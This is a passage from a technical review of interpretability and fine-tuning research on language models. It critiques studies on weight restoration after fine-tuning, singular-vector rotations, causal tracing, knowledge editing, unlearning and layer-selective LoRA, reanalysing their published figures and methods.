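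| Share of weights restored | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 44.96 | 52.43 | 58.80 | 57.70 | 55.22 |
| 1% | +1.77 | +1.29 | +1.05 | +0.98 | +0.66 |
| 5% | +4.89 | +3.53 | +2.30 | +1.95 | +2.12 |
| 10% | +7.14 | +4.71 | +2.87 | +2.32 | +3.02 |
| 20% | +9.85 | +5.90 | +3.41 | +1.23 | +3.44 |
| 40% | +10.48 | −30.37 | +1.17 | −50.78 | +1.28 |
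| 60% | −43.48 | −51.31 | −57.18 | −57.19 | −54.62 |

The ID test has 9,555 questions, so the larger gains are well beyond chance. OOD accuracy improved too, by up to 5.1 points for level 0. With only 240 training examples, the gains were smaller, from 0.7 points for level 4 to 4.4 for level 0.

Part of the benefit comes from undoing excess training. The best restored level 0 model scored 55.4%, almost the same as the model trained on only 240 examples. But restoration raised the level 2 model to 62.2%, higher than anything it reached with 240 examples.

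Restoring 20% of the weights also raised accuracy on the training questions for levels 1 to 4, including from 83.4% to 89.1% for level 2. At level 0, where the model had the most to learn, training accuracy fell from 16.6% to 15.2%. The restored weights may therefore have held a little of the new knowledge.

Restoration helped less on two other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, restoring 10% of the weights raised accuracy from 57.7% to 59.6%. That is a difference of about 25 of the test's 1,319 problems, which could easily be due to chance. With 40% restored, accuracy was zero. On XSum, a news summarisation task, ROUGE-1, which measures overlap with reference summaries, stayed at 42.57 with 10% restored and fell to 41.31 with 20%.

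The collapse at 60% doesn't show that the remaining weights held facts, because restoring enough weights could bring back format errors, as in the card game. Testing the pre-trained model with the same prompts would help separate these errors from lost knowledge.

### What the ranking measures

From these results, Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the parameter updates in SFT add no knowledge. They base this figure on their finding that the top 20% of weights account for about 92% of the total change. But they calculate total change by summing the relative changes r, and r can be very large for a weight that started near zero. A weight that goes from 0.00001 to 0.00003 has an r of 2, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.11 has an r of 0.1, although it moved 500 times as far.

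This measure would show strong concentration even if fine-tuning had moved every weight by the same amount. Suppose that the starting values of N weights lie evenly on both sides of zero. The k-th largest r is then proportional to 1/k, and the share of the total held by the top fraction q is

$$\text{share}(q) \approx \frac{\ln(qN) + 0.58}{\ln N + 0.58}$$

With eight billion weights, the formula gives 80% for the top 1%, 90% for the top 10% and 93% for the top 20%. Ye and colleagues found about 71%, 87% and 92%, so the concentration in their data is no greater than we would expect from changes of equal size.

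In this equal-change example, restoring the top 20% of weights removes only 20% of the squared size of the update, so the restored model is still 89% as far from the pre-trained model as the fine-tuned model was. Describing this as undoing 90% of the updates greatly overstates the intervention.

The accuracy gains are real whatever the percentage means, but they don't show that the ranking identified especially harmful weights. Restoring a random 20%, or slightly scaling down the whole update, might work as well. Ye and colleagues compare the method with LoRA and other training methods, but not with these simpler ways of weakening an update.

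*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) uses the same ratio, together with the size of each change, to choose which changes to remove, treating a high ratio as a sign that a change is likely to cause forgetting. Tang, Wang and colleagues tested this method in *HyperRepair* (2026) on LoRA-tuned models, using three fine-tuning tasks and 15 general benchmarks. Averaging their published scores gives the following results.

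| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After removing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 46.6 |

The method recovered about a third of the loss in Qwen and a ninth in Llama. Much of the forgetting must therefore come from changes it leaves in place, from how those changes combine, or from changes it gives too little weight.

### Where the removable changes are

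Ye and colleagues also counted how the redundant updates in Llama-3-8B are distributed over its 32 layers. An even distribution would put 3.13% in each. The first layer has the most, at 3.77%, the last has the least, at 2.84%, and the share stays close to 3% between layers 3 and 29. Ye and colleagues suggest that the early layers handle meanings the model learned well in pre-training, while the last ones format the output, but these differences are small.

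They also report that the feed-forward matrices contain most of the redundant updates. This is almost entirely because those matrices contain most of the weights:

| Matrix | Share of redundant updates | Share of a layer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Down-projection | 28.9% | 26.9% |
| Up-projection | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| Gate-projection | 23.4% | 26.9% |
| W_O | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| W_Q | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| W_V | 2.6% | 1.9% |
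| W_K | 1.1% | 1.9% |

Together, the feed-forward matrices hold 80.5% of the redundant updates and 80.8% of the weights. The differences are proportionally larger within attention, where W_V and W_O have more than their share of redundant updates and W_K has little more than half of its share. The ranking itself might cause these differences, because a matrix whose weights are generally small will have more weights near zero.

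In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues restored whole blocks of four layers to their pre-trained weights. They don't say how many training examples they used, but the results for the middle blocks closely match those of their 240-example models. The first column below shows those models' scores with no layers restored. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training facts | No restoration | Layers 0–3 | Layers 4–7 | Five blocks in layers 8–27 | Layers 28–31 |
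|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 55.3 | 9.8 | 57.1 | 55.1 to 55.6 | 57.6 |
| Level 1 | 58.0 | 21.6 | 58.2 | 57.8 to 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Level 2 | 59.3 | 53.8 | 56.5 | 59.0 to 59.5 | 34.7 |
| Level 3 | 59.1 | 2.8 | 59.4 | 59.1 to 59.2 | 50.8 |
| Level 4 | 54.0 | 4.0 | 53.7 | 53.1 to 54.0 | 47.3 |

The first four layers clearly matter, but probably not for storing facts. Restoring them lowered the level 3 model's score by 56 points and the level 2 model's by less than 6, although both had trained on the same topics. There is no obvious reason for the two models to store facts about locations in different layers. More likely, the restoration broke the level 3 model's answer format and left the level 2 model's mostly working.

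Restoring any one block between layers 8 and 27 made almost no difference. SFT may have put nothing important there, or the blocks may be redundant. Restoring all 20 layers together would show which explanation is right. The result differs from those in the previous section, where the second quarter of several Llama models stood out.

The first layers hold slightly more than their share of the updates that Ye and colleagues call redundant, yet restoring those layers completely does the most damage. They therefore seem to contain both changes that the model can lose and changes that it needs.

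### Do singular values change or not?

He and Cao compared four base models with two released descendants of each, an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version that DeepSeek had trained on long worked solutions from a stronger model. For every matrix, they divided each singular value after training by the corresponding one before it. The averages below cover the largest 90% of singular values in all layers.

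| Base model | Instruction-tuned, all matrices | Reasoning, W_O | Reasoning, other matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90 to 0.91 | 1.36 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90 to 0.91 | 1.38 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

The ratios vary little within a model, so He and Cao describe the change as near-uniform scaling. Jin and colleagues treat the singular-value changes in their card-game models, which are at most 0.005, as noise. Both descriptions fit the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B models, where the ratio is almost exactly 1. The noise explanation doesn't fit the Qwen2.5-Math models or W_O in the reasoning models, because a ratio of 0.90 or 1.4 across thousands of singular values can't be noise.

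Qwen models appear on both sides of the split, so it doesn't follow model family. It seems to depend more on how each developer trained its models. Some of these models, such as Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, were trained with other methods in addition to SFT.

As described earlier, restoring the singular values undoes the whole update when the update is a uniform scaling. The small effect Jin and colleagues got from restoring them may therefore not carry over to a model such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

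He and Cao compare the scaling to a temperature control on attention. The match between a query and a key depends on both W_Q and W_K, so multiplying each matrix by 0.9 multiplies every attention score by 0.81 and spreads attention more evenly. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would also scale the singular values uniformly, so the scaling could be a by-product of training.

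To test whether the exact singular values matter, He and Cao replaced them with rescaled values from the base model:

$$W = U_{\text{post}}\,(\alpha\, S_{\text{base}})\,V_{\text{post}}^{\top}$$

When the factor α was rounded to 0.9, 1.0 or 1.4, the instruction-tuned models mostly kept their scores. A control with singular values from another pre-trained Qwen model scored zero on everything. However, those values averaged only about two thirds of the originals, so either their smaller overall size or their different relative sizes could have broken the model.

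### Rotations shared by the two sides of a matrix

The other finding concerns the singular vectors. If U and V change by the rotations

$$Q_U = U_{\text{base}}^{\top} U_{\text{post}}, \qquad Q_V = V_{\text{base}}^{\top} V_{\text{post}}$$

He and Cao find that Q_U and Q_V are nearly equal, so the two sides of a matrix undergo nearly the same rotation. This held in all four model groups and in Mistral, Gemma and several models trained with RL. They don't claim that different matrices, such as W_Q and the up-projection, share a rotation.

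He and Cao argue that this shared rotation encodes the core of what the model learned after pre-training. But almost any small update would produce it. Let a be the rotation that an update causes between the i-th and j-th vectors in U, and b the same for V. The expression for a small update given earlier, with its entries c, leads to

$$a + b = \frac{c_{ij} + c_{ji}}{\sigma_j - \sigma_i}, \qquad a - b = \frac{c_{ij} - c_{ji}}{\sigma_j + \sigma_i}$$

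The first equation describes the rotation that the two sides share, and the second describes the difference between their rotations. If the singular values are 1.01 and 1, the shared part is divided by 0.01 and the difference by 2.01. For entries of similar size, this makes the shared part about 200 times as large as the difference.

Many neighbouring singular values in a large matrix are this close, and their vectors rotate most. Jin, Lv and colleagues measured rotations of 25 to 30 degrees for the leading vectors, those with the largest singular values, rising towards 90 degrees for those with the smallest. He and Cao found that the leading vectors hardly moved.

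For comparison, He and Cao used two separately trained base models, whose weights differ far more than those of a base model and its fine-tuned version. A better control would add random noise to the base model's weights, scaled to the size of the fine-tuning update. If the noise also produced a shared rotation, the rotation would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

### Rebuilding attention and feed-forward matrices

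He and Cao also tested the pairing of U and V by changing only one side. In their "ablation", they put the base model's V next to the fine-tuned U. In their "restoration", they started from the base model's V and applied the rotation measured in U:

$$W_{\text{ablation}} = U_{\text{post}} S_{\text{post}} V_{\text{base}}^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{restoration}} = U_{\text{post}} S_{\text{post}} \left(V_{\text{base}}\, U_{\text{base}}^{\top} U_{\text{post}}\right)^{\top}$$

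The reverse version keeps V and changes U. "Restoration" here means trying to rebuild the fine-tuned matrix, not returning it to an earlier state as it does elsewhere. The researchers applied each change to either all the attention matrices or all the feed-forward matrices in the model, because errors from changing both groups together might add up and break the model.

Every ablated model produced nonsense and scored zero. A tiny, harmless update can have the same effect. Take the earlier example in which fine-tuning swaps 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal of a matrix. Both versions leave a vector almost unchanged, but combining the new U with the old V gives

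$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1.01 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which exchanges the two directions. The failure of the ablated models shows that each vector in U needs its partner in V, which is true of any singular value decomposition.

The rebuilt models did much better. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for the instruction-tuned models, with the two versions of each rebuild side by side. (The paper's short and long tables disagree about which version some of the attention scores belong to, so the order here follows the long one.)

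| Model | Original | Singular values replaced | Attention rebuilt | Feed-forward rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.1 | 85.6 | 84.5 and 84.0 | 61.5 and 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 95.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 and 94.3 | 86.1 and 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.2 | 94.1 | 94.1 and 93.9 | 93.6 and 94.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 | 34.9 | 30.2 and 31.2 | 24.1 and 44.0 |

Rebuilding attention worked well in all three Qwen models but lowered Llama's accuracy by about four points. Rebuilding the feed-forward matrices was less reliable. One of the two versions lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy by 24 points and made the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model collapse. In Llama, one version lowered accuracy by 11 points and the other raised it by 9. The method therefore approximates feed-forward updates less well, but this doesn't mean that the feed-forward matrices hold more of the new knowledge.

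The scores for the reasoning models are harder to interpret because He and Cao cut off answers at 1,024 tokens. The smallest model's answers averaged 952 tokens, and it scored 7% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 62.7% to 82.5% on GSM8K after one feed-forward rebuild, but its average answer also shrank from 729 tokens to 424, so the gain may only reflect that it finished more answers before the cutoff.

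### When a layer is too large a unit

If one part of a layer's update helps a task and another part harms it, restoring the whole layer measures only their net effect. Suppose undoing the changes to W_V would raise accuracy by four points and undoing the changes to the down-projection would lower it by four. If the effects add up, restoring both matrices leaves accuracy unchanged, and the layer looks irrelevant.

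Harm spread thinly over the whole model is also easy to miss. If the 9.85-point gain at level 0 came equally from all 32 layers, each would contribute 0.31 points, less than the 0.43 points that one hand is worth in the card-game test. A layer sweep on that test could detect a large effect in a few layers but miss a larger total effect spread across all of them.

Jin and colleagues also restored only some singular directions, in every layer at once. In Llama, OOD accuracy recovered when they restored the strongest 768 directions and again when they restored the last 1,024. ID accuracy fell significantly once they had restored the strongest 2,560. Qwen's OOD accuracy again changed little. This suggests differences within matrices, but mixing directions from two checkpoints can distort a matrix, as the earlier examples showed.

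Ye and colleagues ranked the weights of the whole model together, and He and Cao changed every layer at once, so neither group tested individual parameters or matrix types separately at different depths. They also did not return one type of matrix to its base weights while leaving the others fine-tuned, so it remains unknown whether attention or feed-forward updates cause more forgetting. An experimenter could test this in the card-game model by restoring only the attention matrices in Llama's first ten layers, then only the feed-forward matrices in those layers, and checking which brings back the OOD accuracy.

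## Tracing where a fine-tuned model looks up facts

The experiments so far changed a model's weights and measured its accuracy over many questions. Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, examines how a model processes a single question, without changing the weights. It measures which activations (the vectors a model computes while processing a prompt) carry the answer. Researchers have used it to argue that fine-tuning moves task knowledge to later layers, but the activations that carry an answer can be in different layers from the weights that changed when the model learned it.

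### Causal tracing step by step

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
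3. Repeat the noised run, but at one token and one layer replace the activation with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Measure how much of the answer's probability returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.6, the effect is 0.599/0.922, or 0.65. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. Hase and colleagues copy only the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, and score each layer by its largest effect over all tokens.

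Copying the whole running vector, as some studies do, produces large effects at both ends of the model almost automatically. After the last layer, copying the final token's vector always restores the answer completely, because the output matrix predicts the next token from that vector alone. Near the input, copying the vector of a noised token removes its noise before most layers have used it.

### Copying activations and restoring weights

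Tracing compares two prompts in one model, while weight restoration compares two sets of weights on the same prompt. The two methods can therefore identify different layers.

Suppose layer 5 looks up the Space Needle's city and layer 20 converts the result into a form the output matrix can use. Copying layer 20's clean output into the noised run restores the answer "Seattle", because that output contains the result of layer 5's lookup. If fine-tuning had taught the model this fact by changing only layer 5, layer 20 would still have a large tracing effect, even though its weights hadn't changed.

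Nief and colleagues, who ran the experiments with invented films described earlier, make a related objection. Replacing an activation also deletes whatever earlier layers had put there, so the experimenter can't tell whether a layer found the information or only passed it on. Swapping a layer's weights instead keeps its input and changes only what the layer computes from it.

### The shift in Llama 2

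In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) traced Llama2-7B and several models derived from it, including MetaMath-7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and CodeLlama-7B. Worked solutions have no single subject or one-word answer, so Zhang et al. changed the method. They added noise to randomly chosen tokens, restored activations, and summed the change in probability over all the tokens of the reference answer. They then averaged this sum over the dataset and divided it by the total for all layers to get each layer's percentage share.

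The lower layers had the larger shares in the base model, but after training the higher layers had more for mathematics, code and commonsense questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pre-trained world knowledge sits mainly in the lower layers and that fine-tuning moves task-specific knowledge to higher ones.

The paper shows the shift in charts but doesn't give a number for its size. The charts' scales stop at 8% for mathematics and 6% for code, while an even split across Llama2-7B's 32 layers would give each about 3.1%. Therefore, no layer has much more than two and a half times an even share, and the traced effect is spread over many layers both before and after training.

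The late layers' percentage share can also change when their effect hasn't. Suppose the early half of a model has a total effect of 6 and the late half 4, so the late half's share is 40%. If training reduces the early half's effect to 3, the late half's share rises to 57%, although its effect is still 4. The unnormalised effects would show whether this happened.

Tracing the same mathematics questions in two models also doesn't separate task knowledge from world knowledge. To separate them, the researchers would need to trace unrelated facts in MetaMath-7B. If those facts had also moved to later layers, the shift would reflect a general change in how the model processes text. CodeLlama is also a weak example of SFT, because Meta produced it by training Llama 2 on a very large amount of code.

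One result from Zhang and colleagues is evidence against using the traced profile to locate where fine-tuning changes the model. When they trained Llama2-7B on mathematics with ordinary LoRA, the size of the weight changes had little correlation with the profile, and the lower layers changed considerably. They use the profile to motivate a training method that limits changes to the lower layers, but their experiments use a fixed schedule instead of measured tracing scores.

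### Does a tracing peak show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that layer should be a good way to change the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They used ROME, which adds a rank-one update to one layer's down-projection matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised that answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

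The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most layers had little variation for the tracing effect to predict. The poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. Still, edits at layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually edit, succeeded even for the many facts whose tracing effects peaked well outside that range. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

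They also designed an editing task that closely matches tracing, in which the input has a noised subject and the edit must raise the probability of the true answer. On this task, tracing effects did relate to editing success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

Tracing may still be right about where a fact is stored, because an edit can succeed without changing the weights that supplied the original answer. The edit can instead add a new answer to the residual stream that outweighs the original. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore poor evidence that layer 6 held the original fact. It also follows that edits don't necessarily have to be made at layer 18 when tracing peaks there.

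### Moving new facts into a pre-trained model

Nief and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using facts that only the fine-tuned model has seen. They fine-tuned four small models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 1.1 2B, on 1,000 invented film records. Their method can switch to the fine-tuned weights for only selected layers, matrices or tokens. A prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" tests whether the model can name the co-star.

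Using fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name, or only at the last token, is sometimes enough. The researchers use "enrichment" for adding information about the co-star at the actor's name, and "recall" for retrieving the co-star at the last token. Using fine-tuned weights at both places recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance in all four models. Recall alone reached 53% in Gemma, and enrichment alone reached 28% in GPT-2 XL. These scores count an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name is among the five most likely next tokens. Enrichment or recall alone did worse when the correct token had to be the most likely one.

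To find which matrices perform recall, the researchers separated knowing a fact from knowing how to answer this type of question. They used the "reversal curse", in which a model trained only on "A starred with B" usually fails when asked who starred with B. One model learned each pair in a single direction, so it knew the task but not the reversed facts, while another learned both directions. The researchers then moved weights from the second model into the first at the last token.

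In Gemma and Llama, the attention output matrix W_O and the feed-forward matrices in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the missing performance. Leaving W_O out of the swap reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The other attention matrices mattered little, as long as the receiving model could already do the task. Earlier work that disabled parts of a model had found attention more important for recall than feed-forward steps. Nief and colleagues suggest the results differ because disabling a component deletes earlier computations, while swapping weights doesn't.

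These results suggest that late layers help recall new facts, but only at one token. The same fine-tuned model can also add the fact when it processes the actor's name, so the fact isn't located only in the late layers. The films and sentence templates are artificial. When the team fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, with rephrased versions of each, the pattern was similar, but each route was weaker on its own.

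### The same fact in early and late layers

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested whether a fact's location affects how a model can use it. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, a 32-layer open model, on two sets of 20 invented facts. Each set had a test that combines a new fact with one the model already knew:

- After learning "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model must say what language people speak in his city. The new fact is the first step.
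- After learning "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", it must name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple. The new fact is the second step.

To find which components held the new facts, the researchers estimated how much the fine-tuning change in each component C would help the pre-trained model:

$$I_C \approx \frac{\partial R}{\partial W_C} \cdot (W_C^{\text{ft}} - W_C^{\text{pre}})$$

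where R is the log-probability of the right answer. When the new fact was the first step, the highest scores were in early and middle feed-forward matrices at the person's name. When it was the second step, they were in late feed-forward matrices at the last token, and late attention heads also contributed.

The formula is only a linear approximation, so the researchers tested it by resetting layers after training and, separately, by freezing them during training. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is perfect and 9.5 is chance.

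| Layers with pre-trained weights | First-step fact | Its implication | Second-step fact | Its implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| All | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| First 24, reset after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| First 24, frozen in training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen in training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

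Resetting the last eight layers hardly affected the model's recall of Tokyo's mayor, but the model could no longer use that fact to answer the temple question. This is probably because the model has to work out "Tokyo" first in the temple question, which leaves only the later layers to look up the mayor. The prompt "The mayor of Tokyo is" names the city, so early layers can do the lookup. The same fact therefore needs to be available in different layers for different questions.

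With the first 24 layers frozen, the last eight learned the facts perfectly, so a model can learn facts in its late layers alone. The reset runs show where it learned them when all layers were free to change. Resetting the first 24 layers after that training badly damaged recall of where people lived. Feng and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning stores facts throughout the model, but more of them in the early and middle layers. The evidence for "more" is weak, because they compare 24 layers with eight. The unequal number of layers is a much less plausible explanation for the opposite effects on the two kinds of implication.

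Feng and colleagues offer this in reply to Hase and colleagues. An edit at almost any layer can change a direct answer, but the edit's location affects whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning. Feng and colleagues recommend editing facts at every depth. They ran the layer tests only on OLMo, with learning rates chosen because they produced this kind of reasoning. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models could also reason this way, though less reliably.

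### Changing how a model retrieves what it knows

Another of their experiments separates a fact from the ability to use it. Feng and colleagues assigned an animal to each city, such as a tiger to Tokyo. They taught a model invented facts linking people to cities, then facts linking the same people to their cities' animals. They took the weight change from the second stage and added it to another copy of the model, which had learned different links between people and cities:

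$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{\text{other facts}} + (W_{\text{facts, then animals}} - W_{\text{facts}})$$

The weight change from training on the animals after teaching the cities improved the average rank of the right animal for the new links from 9.13 to 1.13. Training on the animals without first teaching the cities produced a change that improved it only to 8.38. The first change had therefore taught the model to go from a person's city to an animal, even with facts that were not in its training data, so fine-tuning can add a way of using facts as well as the facts themselves.

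Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* whether training can also stop a model from retrieving stored knowledge without removing it. Unlearning trains a model to stop giving information about a topic, such as Harry Potter. The researchers applied two fine-tuning methods for unlearning to LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, using ten topics per model.

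They divide a feed-forward step into two parts:

$$\text{FeedForward}(x) = m\, W_{\text{down}}, \qquad m = f(x)$$

The rows of the down-projection matrix are called "value vectors", and many researchers regard them as stored knowledge. The coefficients m determine how much of each value vector the layer adds for a given input. In a Llama model, the up- and gate-projections compute m.

Hong and colleagues restored each part, five layers at a time, and compared the model's output scores over the next 30 tokens with those of the original model. Their recovery score is 1 if the output scores match and 0 if restoration brings them no closer. In a stricter version, they kept the other parts in their unlearned state.

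| What they restored | Highest score | Highest score with other parts held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 in LLaMA, 0.2 in OLMo |
| Feed-forward coefficients | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients | Above 0.9 | Not tested |

The high scores for coefficients came from the last two or three layers. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it, mainly by altering the coefficients in these layers.

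The comparison is uneven, however, because they restored the value vectors as weights but copied the coefficients as activations from the original model. Those coefficients depend on everything the original model computed in earlier layers, including any facts it already retrieved. Copying them into the last layers could bring back the answer even if unlearning had changed only the weights of layer 10. A fairer test would restore the up- and gate-projection weights in the last layers and let the unlearned model compute its own coefficients.

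The result for value vectors is more informative because it comes from actually restoring weights. It shows that changes to the value vectors in any five neighbouring layers were not what kept the model from answering. Restoring the value vectors in all layers together would also rule out redundant changes in several places. The result may not carry over to SFT on new tasks, since these unlearning methods directly train the model to avoid certain answers. As training continued, the model's answers to unrelated questions also changed, which is more consistent with a broad change in how it answers than with the removal of particular facts.

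Other studies separate storage from retrieval without locating either in particular layers. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models on invented biographies until they could predict the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people. Accuracy on questions about the other half was close to zero, even though the models had memorised those biographies too. Adding varied versions of the biographies to pre-training improved accuracy on these questions.

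*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a similar result mathematically. In its simplified model, the feed-forward step stores the facts. Fine-tuning doesn't need to revisit every fact, but it must cover enough of the relations and phrasings through which the model learned them. If it covers too few, the model can still fail to retrieve stored facts when a question uses the new format.

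*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which a model can use to infer new relations, from "inert" facts, which it can only repeat. How easily a linear probe could read facts before fine-tuning predicted these inferences better than recall did, even after the researchers controlled for recall and for how often the facts' subjects appeared. A restoration experiment that scores only direct recall could therefore miss damage to a model's ability to use facts it can still recall.

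## Training or protecting only some layers

Researchers can test a map of which layers hold new skills and which hold older abilities by training or protecting only the layers it identifies. If the map is correct, this should work better than training or protecting an equal number of other layers, provided the learning rate is tuned separately for each set. Few studies make this comparison. Most compare the chosen layers only with training all layers, which can do worse for reasons unrelated to where skills are stored.

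### Training one segment at a time

Zhao and colleagues expected training to work best in the middle layers, because their measurements suggested that new knowledge overwrites less there. Their method, Mid-Block Efficient Tuning, divides a model's layers into five equal segments and adds LoRA matrices to only some of them. They label each configuration with five digits, ordered from input to output, using a 1 for each trained segment. The label 01000 must therefore mean that only the second segment from the input is trained, although they describe it as "upper-middle".

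These are the GSM8K scores they give in their text, with the code for each choice:

| Model | All layers | Best middle choice | One edge segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.19 | not stated | 0.135 (00001) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (01000) | not stated |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (01110) | 0.22 (10000) |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (01100) | 0.25 (10000) |

Every score is a multiple of 0.005, which would always happen with a sample of 200 problems but would be very unlikely with the full test of 1,319. If the sample was that small, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 19 problems, or about two standard errors. The two larger models gained six problems each, which could easily be chance. Picking the best of several choices also inflates the winner's score. If five equally good choices were each tested on a separate sample of 200 problems, the best would beat their average by almost four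 points by chance.

The all-layer scores are also odd, because the 32-billion-parameter model beats the 7-billion-parameter one by only one point. A model more than four times as large should solve many more school problems. Something other than mathematical ability, perhaps the answer format or the training settings, probably lowered all the scores.

Zhao and colleagues don't report the learning rate or any separate tuning for each choice of segments. At a shared learning rate, training all five segments can change the model's behaviour much more than training one. If the rate was too high for the full model, a lower one might have closed the gap. The LoRA rank is also unclear. They list ranks of 8 and 64 and say that the number of trainable weights stays nearly constant. But one segment at rank 64 has 1.6 times as many trainable weights as all five at rank 8, and one segment at the same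 rank as the full model has a fifth as many.

A finer test on the 13-billion-parameter model used ToxiGen, in which a model has to recognise hateful statements. With ten segments, accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for training the layers between 20% and 80% of the depth. Their figures fit a different range better, because the seventh and eighth segments both lie inside the recommended one, yet the seventh did no better than the first and the eighth, at 0.422, did clearly worse. All the scores are below 0.5, roughly what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question, so the differences may reflect a bias towards one answer more than an ability to recognise hate speech.

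The evidence on forgetting is a small difference in perplexity:

| Trained segments, OLMo2-13B | Perplexity on IFEval | Perplexity on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| All (11111) | 14.70 | 13.76 |
| First (10000) | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| Last (00001) | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| Third and fourth (00110) | 14.54 | 13.60 |

The largest rise is only 1.3%. Training two middle segments raised perplexity less than training either edge segment alone, as the map predicts, but this would also happen if the middle segments had learned less. The model with the best GSM8K score at this size used 01110, so the table doesn't show that one choice of layers leads to both more learning and less forgetting.

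### Holding back the early layers

Zhang and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in L2-LoRA. Their tracing results suggested that general knowledge sits in the early layers, so they let every layer train but penalise changes near the input more heavily:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} s_\ell\, \lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert^2$$

Here ΔW_ℓ is the LoRA update in layer ℓ, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and s_ℓ sets its strength in each layer. The value of s_ℓ is 1 in the first third of the model and a smaller constant τ in the last third. In between, it falls along a cubic curve:

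$$s_\ell = \tau + (1 - \tau)\left(1 - \frac{\ell - \ell_i}{\ell_f - \ell_i}\right)^3$$

where ℓ_i and ℓ_f are the layers at one third and two thirds of the depth. If τ were 0.1, the penalty halfway through the model would already be down to 0.21.

On GSM8K, Llama2-7B scored 65.3% with L2-LoRA, 60.6% with ordinary LoRA and 66.5% with full fine-tuning. L2-LoRA solved about 62 more problems than ordinary LoRA, but the ordinary LoRA figure comes from another team's paper, so differences in the training setup may explain part of the gain.

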